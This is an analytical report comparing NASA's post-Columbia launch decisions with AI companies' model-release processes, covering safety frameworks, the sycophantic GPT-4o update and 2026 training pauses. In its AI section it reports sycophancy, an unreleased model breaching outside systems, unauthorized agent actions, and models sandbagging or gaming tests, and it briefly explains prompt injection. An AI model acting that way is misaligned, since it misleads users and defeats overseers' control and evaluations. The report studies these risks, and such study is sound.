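| An independent technical authority | Engineers paid by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, would set technical requirements, grant all waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly | Shuttle managers could not have declined to record the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly |
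| An independent safety organization | The headquarters safety office would direct the shuttle's safety staff and have its own money | Safety staff could have paid for their own analysis |
| Training for the Mission Management Team | Managers would rehearse emergencies in orbit with incomplete information, working with engineers at several sites | Managers would have had practice in finding out who wanted pictures and why |
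| A schedule matched to resources | Managers would regularly check whether a deadline was adding risk, and whether that risk was acceptable | Managers might have moved the Node 2 date |

The technical authority was the biggest change. Until then, the managers who had to meet the schedule also decided whether to waive a requirement. Under the Board's plan, they would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an early launch. Someone unaffected by delays might also be too reluctant to launch, so a more senior official would still sometimes have to settle disagreements between that person and the managers.

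The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's advice about schedules was almost the same as the Rogers Commission's in 1986. The Board knew that NASA might resist or forget its recommendations too, so it asked for annual progress reports to Congress and left enforcement to Congress and the White House.

Sean O'Keefe appointed a Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether NASA had met the 15 recommendations the Board wanted completed before the next launch. In its final report in August 2005, the group found that NASA had met 12, including those on training and the schedule. It had not met the other three because it had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, made the orbiter tough enough to survive strikes, or developed a reliable way to repair the heat shield in orbit.

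These results are weaker evidence of organizational change than the score suggests. The Board required only "a detailed plan" for the technical authority and the independent safety program before the next flight, so NASA could meet the requirement without showing that either worked. Seven members of the Task Group added a separate statement criticizing NASA's leadership and the rigor of its engineering.

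### STS-114: the foam comes off again

Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005. NASA had replaced the bipod ramps with heaters, but about two minutes into the flight a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound broke off a different ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. Managers had judged this ramp safe to leave in place before the launch, so NASA had misjudged the foam again after two and a half years of work on it.

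Managers reacted very differently from how they had in 2003. New cameras showed the loss at once, and the next day NASA suspended further shuttle flights. The crew scanned the wings with sensors on a long boom, and astronauts on the space station photographed Discovery's underside as the shuttle approached.

The pictures showed two strips of filler sticking out between tiles. Engineers could not agree on how much extra heat the strips would cause during re-entry. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia, now chaired the Mission Management Team, which had an astronaut pull the strips out on a spacewalk. As NASA's written rules had always implied, the engineers' disagreement was enough to justify removing the strips, without proof that they were dangerous.

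### STS-121: two recorded objections

NASA removed the ramp that had failed on STS-114, but dozens of smaller foam wedges, called ice/frost ramps, remained on the tank. Engineers had not yet found a better design for them. The program's risk assessment rated a catastrophe from ice/frost ramp foam as probable over the remaining life of the shuttle.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-121 in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, the head of safety, both declared themselves "no-go". The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He gave his reasons publicly:

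- The danger was to the orbiter rather than the crew. If foam damaged the heat shield, the astronauts could stay on the space station until another shuttle collected them.
- The shuttle was due to retire in 2010. A long delay would leave less time for the remaining flights and create more schedule pressure later.

Scolese and O'Connor wrote their objections on the flight certificate, but noted that they would not try to block the launch, because the crew had a refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned with little damage.

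This decision did more than any other NASA made after Columbia to show that managers could overrule dissent properly. The objectors were senior, the decision-maker heard them directly, and everyone could see who had disagreed and why. It was a marked change for O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers about the pictures in January 2003.

Griffin's reasons were weaker than his procedure. His first reason relied on a rescue shuttle that would have launched with the same kind of foam ramps, and the plan worked only if the crew found the damage. In his second, he treated the 2010 deadline as fixed and accepted risk to meet it. But he understood what he was risking, since he said that losing another orbiter would lead him to end the program.

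### Starliner: a fight about the way home

After retiring the shuttle in 2011, NASA paid companies to carry its astronauts. In 2014 it gave Boeing a fixed-price contract for $4.2 billion and SpaceX one for $2.6 billion, so that one spacecraft could fly if the other was grounded, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Thrusters on Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022.

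NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of more thruster trouble and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner on 5 June 2024. As the capsule approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew got four of the thrusters working again and docked. SpaceQ (2026) reported that seven of the eight helium manifolds in the propulsion system also leaked during the mission.

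Managers then spent weeks arguing about whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. NASA brought it back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA's own investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about how the Starliner decisions were made, and the agency published their report in February 2026. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) describes managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program who seemed ready to bring the crew back before engineers had resolved their concerns. One person recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The investigators wrote that the belief that leaders had already decided "created organizational silence".

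*We failed them*, in The Space Review, reports that some staff also felt NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers described the same reversal in 1986. There was less excuse for it in 2024, because Wilmore and Williams could wait on the station for another spacecraft. Some people suspected that managers who had worked on the shuttle still saw accepting the risk as the only way to get a crew home.

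Dissent did affect the outcome. NASA's technical authorities (the engineers and safety officials with formal power to object), the space station program and the flight operations staff all felt that program managers undervalued or ignored them. According to the passage Roberto reprints, it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision. The objectors worked outside the commercial crew program, and managers above that program could order the extra work. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team had neither advantage, so this part of the Board's plan seems to have lasted and helped, although it worked late and people shouted a lot in the process.

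NASA was worse at recording the concerns. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, staff complained that people dismissed questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope" and that no procedure made sure anyone answered them. NASA also did not declare the thruster failures a mishap during the flight. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew came home.

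NASA was right to keep the astronauts off Starliner, even though the empty capsule landed safely and they would have survived that descent. A thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, leaving no backup for that axis of control. The investigators concluded that one more failure there "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

The decision to launch them on it is much harder to defend. Investigators found that NASA had accepted the thruster risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", meaning that the thrusters might get hotter than their tested limits. Like the foam before Columbia, this was a fault that had appeared on earlier flights and that nobody had properly explained. The investigators named three root causes:

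- NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the program and knew too little about the spacecraft it was accepting.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so its thrusters operated outside the range for which they were qualified.
- The commercial crew program was so keen to have two successful providers that it accepted more risk.

The schedule added to the strain. Launch dates kept slipping, and in the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch.

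Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership" rather than hardware. The decisions were made under his predecessor, which made them easier for him to criticize, but the investigators had finished their work before he took office. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which covers anything from $2 million in damage to the loss of a crew.

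NASA has since slowed Starliner's return to flight. In February 2026, managers were still talking about an uncrewed flight in April and possibly a crewed one by the end of the year. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reported in September that the uncrewed flight would launch in December or January and that astronauts would not fly until 2028, after Boeing had redesigned the thruster valves. By late October, the uncrewed flight was scheduled for January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026).

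### Artemis II: flying with a known flaw

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I in 2022. Its heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. Instead, chunks of char broke off in more than 100 places. In May 2024, NASA's Office of Inspector General listed the heat shield among problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew".

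NASA announced the cause that December. The blocks were not porous enough, so gas built up inside them and cracked the charred layer. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, the more porous parts of the shield had not lost char in the same way, which supported this explanation. NASA therefore had a tested explanation before it put astronauts behind the shield, which it did not have for the bipod foam loss when it launched Columbia.

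The shield for Artemis II had the same flaw. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's route through the atmosphere so that the shield would be hot for less time. Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026) reported that a new shield would have taken too long and that officials thought another uncrewed test would cost too much. NASA also argued that changing how it made the blocks would bring new uncertainties.

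Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, accepted the plan. "This is a deviant heat shield," he said in KSL's *NASA is about to send people to the moon*, but he thought NASA understood the problem. Two heat shield engineers disagreed. Dan Rasky, who had just retired from NASA, called the decision "reckless", according to The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Ed Pope put the chance of the shield failing at between one in 50 and one in five, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*.

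The most persistent critic was Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher who had flown on STS-114. He objected to NASA's Crack Indicator Tool, a simplified model that engineers had fitted to tests on samples four to six inches across. The actual shield is 16.5 feet wide, curved, and subject to vibration and air pressure that the model leaves out. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) compares this with the use of the Crater model on Columbia. The comparison has some merit, because in both cases engineers called a model conservative after checking it only on small samples. But NASA could also examine the full-size shield from Artemis I, and Columbia's engineers had nothing like that.

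NASA Administrator Isaacman invited Camarda to a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026. By Camarda's account, Isaacman opened by saying that the decision to fly was final. Camarda says he had one day to read the technical documents and was not allowed to present his case. He also says that the head of the independent review team ruled out dissenting opinions in its report, and that NASA redacted nearly all of the report before publishing it.

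Camarda was an angry participant, and his account contains mistakes. For example, he says that the foam that hit Columbia was 6,000 times the size of Crater's test pieces, but the Board's figure was 400. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* describes a friendlier discussion that January between the review team, NASA engineers and two worried former astronauts, who afterwards "appeared to accept" the decision. Camarda did not accept it and kept objecting in public.

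NASA had given its critics reasons, and an administrator can't reopen a two-year investigation for every objection. But if Camarda is right about the meeting, NASA held it to explain a decision rather than to test it. His claim about the review team is more serious, because a report that allows only one opinion, and that the public can't read, gives outsiders no way of knowing whether the experts agreed. On STS-121, by contrast, anyone reading the flight certificate could see that two senior officials disagreed.

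Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April with its four astronauts safe. That is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because even Pope estimated that the crew had an 80 to 98 percent chance of getting home.

The shield's condition is better evidence. NASA counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and attributed the improvement to the new route, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). Camarda had predicted that changing the route would do little, because he calculated that 40 to 45 percent of the larger chunks lost on Artemis I had come off during the first period of heating. He was wrong about that, and the result supports NASA's explanation of the damage. It doesn't show that the Crack Indicator Tool could have predicted nine spots, or that NASA was right to try the new route for the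 first time with people aboard.

NASA (2026) announced in October 2026 that further analysis had confirmed the shield "performed as expected". Engineers at Marshall are still testing samples cut from it. NASA plans to use a more porous version of Avcoat on Artemis III.

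## How do AI developers decide to release a model, and what do known cases show?

An AI developer releases a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, when it gives users, customers or its own staff access to it. Like NASA with the shuttle, the developer tests its own product and judges whether the results are good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they test for and what they plan to do if a model is capable of serious harm. They wrote these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

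The latest published versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been preparing a replacement for its framework since August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
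|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts, who write a Risk Report | A Safety Advisory Group, which reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | Staff, who write a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An internal launch review forum |

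### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic looks for four dangerous abilities in its models:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the few specialists who could design new weapons of this kind
- committing sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by tampering with the training of the next model
- automating research so thoroughly that progress in AI itself speeds up dramatically

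Staff test what a model can do on dangerous tasks and look for deception and other unwanted behavior. They also attack its safeguards to see whether users could get around them. In-house experts then use the results to argue how large the overall risk is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about sabotage as eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals its developer did not intend) that nobody has noticed. The report also lists ways this argument could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than staff believe, or might recognize tests more often, which would make the tests a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

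Colleagues criticize the draft, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Both must approve the report, so either could presumably refuse, but Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree.

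Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if it relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it can release a model between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, the company must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, this analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. Staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read about its risks, although Anthropic also reviews models before internal use.

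Anthropic employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. These are advantages over Thiokol in 1986, but the reporting channel covers only breaches. An employee who thinks a decision followed the policy but was still wrong can criticize the report but cannot block the release.

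### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that approach in February 2026. It now recommends that every leading developer "make a strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone, arguing that if careful companies stopped and others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

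Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show their models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds. The concern about careless rivals is reasonable, but these conditions mean the strict standard binds Anthropic only when competition is weak or competitors are already careful.

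On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In documentation dated a day earlier, the company judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

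Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and systematic checks of how its models behave. If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer approved by the Trust must read the private version and publish comments. The reviewer can disagree publicly but cannot veto the decision, and the comments may come after it is made.

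Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research. The company added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It rates the most dangerous abilities High or Critical. Under its framework, it does not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards while still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group assesses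 the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The leadership can reject this advice, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

The word "sufficiently" leaves as much room for judgment as the "sufficient rationale" that Marshall accepted for flying with an open problem. In 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

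It is also unclear how strong OpenAI's safety staff are. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI left at around the same time, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but their departures do not show that they had objected to a release.

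Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reached one needed a safety case, a documented argument that the company had reduced the risks to a manageable level. AI News reported that this requirement covered large-scale use inside the company as well as public launches. An internal body must approve the safety case before broad release, according to ConductAtlas. According to Google (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section "thin" and criticizes the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

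### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of testers raising doubts before a release is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as an emergency fix, and began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

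Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

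ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI on the choice it faced: "should we withhold deploying this update despite positive evaluations and A/B test results". OpenAI released the update and later admitted that this was a mistake. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, which he called "vibe checks".

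Under OpenAI's framing, the update would go out unless someone had a good enough reason to hold it back. The testers had noticed something odd but had not identified the fault. This put them in a weaker position than Boisjoly, who could explain why cold would slow an O-ring and had photographs of the soot.

The favorable numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. An A/B test measures whether people like a model, and people often like flattery, so a model could score well because it was sycophantic. Adding more users would not have fixed this. OpenAI needed to test whether the model agreed with people when it should not.

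One case does not show that testers' impressions should always decide whether a model is released. The public knows about these doubts because the update failed. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight such unease deserves. Here, though, the testers' doubts justified a few more days of testing, since the update was not urgent.

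OpenAI changed its process afterwards. Franzen reported that it would formally consider behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI also acknowledged that numbers alone are not always the best way to judge a model.

### Earlier reports of rushed testing

The press also reported complaints about OpenAI's testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing the original GPT-4o in about a week, to meet a launch date leaders had already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

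Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has since replaced the models involved. The cut in testing time from months to days is weak evidence that the tests got worse, since faster tests can be as good. The claim that leaders set a launch date before they had the safety results is more worrying, because staff would then have had to justify a delay.

### Models held back in 2026

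In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or paused training for safety reasons, and the US government restricted a model that was already public.

| When | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release | It was too good at finding security flaws in software |
| June | The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 days after its release | A government order |
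| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| August | OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | A model had reached outside systems during a test, and another might be rated Critical |
| November | Anthropic disclosed a pause in general releases of new advanced models and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next one | To give safety and security work time to catch up |

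Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model because of what it could do. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described it as similarly capable, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Officials restricted Fable within days, so the company's decision to release it was not final.

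OpenAI's pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards.

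The framework seems to have had some effect in this case, because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development and OpenAI paused a training run while it strengthened them. But OpenAI also paused the run because of an earlier incident, from which it learned that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

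*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Mythos 5. The company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Such a condition is stricter than a fixed delay because time alone does not satisfy it.

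The delay Anthropic disclosed in November was different because no incident had forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment work. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause in general releases on the same day. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

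The companies lost time to these delays, so the delays are better evidence of caution than a published promise. They do not show whether an employee's objection can stop a release, because the public information is mainly leaders' explanations of their own decisions. For now, the companies largely decide how much delay is enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and said the point was for companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

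The summer's incidents also show that waiting until a public launch to make the main safety decision can be too late. OpenAI's model did not have to be publicly available to get into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company was still working towards.

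### What state laws require

Three states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced models. The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois law come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious safety incidents within 15 days; do not punish staff who report dangers |
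| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties for large developers, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

GovAI describes the companies' earlier voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI.

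Under these requirements, a company still sets most of its own standards and makes its own release decisions. Incident reports reach the authorities after something has gone wrong, and a yearly audit will come too late for many releases. California's protection for staff would have helped McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified, but it would not have let them stop the launch, and it does not let an AI company's employees stop a release. Amodei and others have proposed stronger laws, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

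### How much of the record is public

Outsiders know far less about any of these decisions than about the two shuttle accidents. The Rogers Commission published Boisjoly's memos, Thiokol's charts, Kilminster's fax and testimony from people on both sides of the teleconference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published Ham's e-mails and the protest that Rocha wrote but never sent. Readers can compare what an engineer wrote with what a manager later remembered, and see where people stopped passing a warning on.

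The only public account of the GPT-4o update is a few paragraphs by OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. They are more credible because they include an embarrassing admission, but OpenAI chose what to include. In the passages about the testers, OpenAI does not name them or disclose how many had doubts or who made the decision. Outsiders cannot check whether the testers' objections were as vague as OpenAI made them sound.

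Anthropic's Risk Reports are much longer and include arguments against the company's own conclusions. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. But it can remove trade secrets and sensitive details from the public version of a Risk Report, though it must disclose that it has done so and tries to give a brief reason.

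Even a complete Risk Report would mainly contain the argument the company accepted. NASA's closest equivalents are the Flight Readiness Review charts, and anyone relying on those in 1985 would not have learned of Boisjoly's July memo.

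## Which lessons apply to AI releases, and where does the comparison fail?

Simon Willison, the programmer who criticized OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update, has predicted a "Challenger disaster" for AI three years in a row, according to *AI state of the union*, a summary of an interview he gave to Lenny's Newsletter. He worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an e-mail. A model is exposed if it can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He considers filters that catch 85 to 97 percent of these attacks inadequate. Even at 97 percent, an attacker who could try 23 unrelated messages would have about an even chance of getting one through.

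Willison (2025) recommended an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI. In Willison's summary, organizations that get away with relaxing their safety standards make the relaxed standards part of their culture. This is the popular reading of the phrase rather than Vaughan's own.

Other writers have compared the shuttle program with the way AI companies test their models. They worry that a company will release a model despite a known weakness in its testing, see no disaster and care less about the weakness next time. Anthropic disclosed an example of such a weakness in February 2026, when it said it had used Claude Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the software for evaluating that same model.

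The disaster Willison predicted has not happened so far, which is some evidence against his prediction, though NASA's managers also took comfort from the absence of disasters. It is easier to test whether the shuttle's lessons would improve a release decision than to test a prediction of disaster.

### Asking for proof of safety

Thiokol's engineers ended up trying to prove that a motor would fail. An AI company puts its testers in the same position if it releases every model they can't show to be dangerous. To take back the burden of proof, the company can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

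A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that releasing a model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer splits this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It might argue that the model adds little to what an amateur could learn from textbooks. If the model does add something, the developer must argue that safeguards stop people from getting that help. The developer also lists its assumptions, such as that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

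A test that finds no danger is only part of this argument, and its value depends on how likely it was to catch the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the test would catch that ability 95 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If the test would catch it only 60 percent of the time, the chance is still about 4 percent. A company could truthfully report "no danger found" in either case. AI tests miss dangerous abilities when testers prompt a model badly, or when the model detects the test and performs below its ability.

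Developers can give evidence that a test would have worked. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that the results were not misleading.

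A company can also reach the right conclusion without supporting it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests, and would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's report if it had seen nothing else. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, Anthropic would have had to do more work even though its conclusion was right.

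Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may have learned to game them. She wants outside groups to investigate the main questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

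She is probably right about the science, but her argument doesn't shift the burden of proof. A developer that cannot state its safety claim precisely enough to test has not shown that its model is safe. For now, safety cases are more useful for dangers that a developer can describe and test for, such as help with weapons, than for loss of control.

### Counting past successes

Every AI developer has earlier models that caused no catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each release carried a nearly 10 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of thirty releases without one.

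AI developers have evidence from large-scale use, which NASA lacked. The shuttle flew nine times in its busiest year before Challenger, whereas millions of people can use a popular model within days. That much use is good evidence about common faults in ordinary conditions, but not about rare faults or what a new model will do with abilities and permissions that earlier models did not have.

It also can't show that a safeguard works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of that document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The company had missed the gap for eleven months, so the classifiers weren't what kept people safe from misuse through it during that time.

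It is good practice to decide in advance which future models the existing evidence will cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this assessment would also cover future models within a specified scope. A written scope marks where the evidence stops applying, as Lund wanted his 53°F limit to do. When a model falls outside that scope, the company needs new evidence, however well the earlier models behaved.

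AI developers have no measure as clear as temperature for telling whether a new model is outside the tested range. They compare models by their test scores, but the best models now reach the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The 95 percent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that the evaluators were reaching the limits of their method. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also become too easy for the models. Once that happens, a developer can't tell whether its new model is slightly or much more capable than the old one, so it should assume that the model is outside the tested range.

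### Carrying objections to the top

Reinartz asked the whole teleconference whether anyone disagreed, and took silence for agreement. The chair of a release meeting could instead ask each expert by name whether they would release the model and what worries them most. Someone would write down each objection in the objector's own words and send it to the final decision-maker, who would have to reply before the release. NASA did most of this before STS-121, when two senior officials wrote their objections on the flight certificate.

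METR's reviews show another way to keep an objection on record, even if the company corrects the report that prompted it. After METR criticized the February report, it expected Anthropic to correct the public version. METR published an updated review to match, but kept its original review online and advised readers to use the original.

Polling people by name has two drawbacks. Some people will object just to protect themselves, since nobody blames an employee for a disaster she voted against, and a chief executive who receives forty objections before every release will soon stop reading them. Also, some employees with serious doubts will share them only anonymously.

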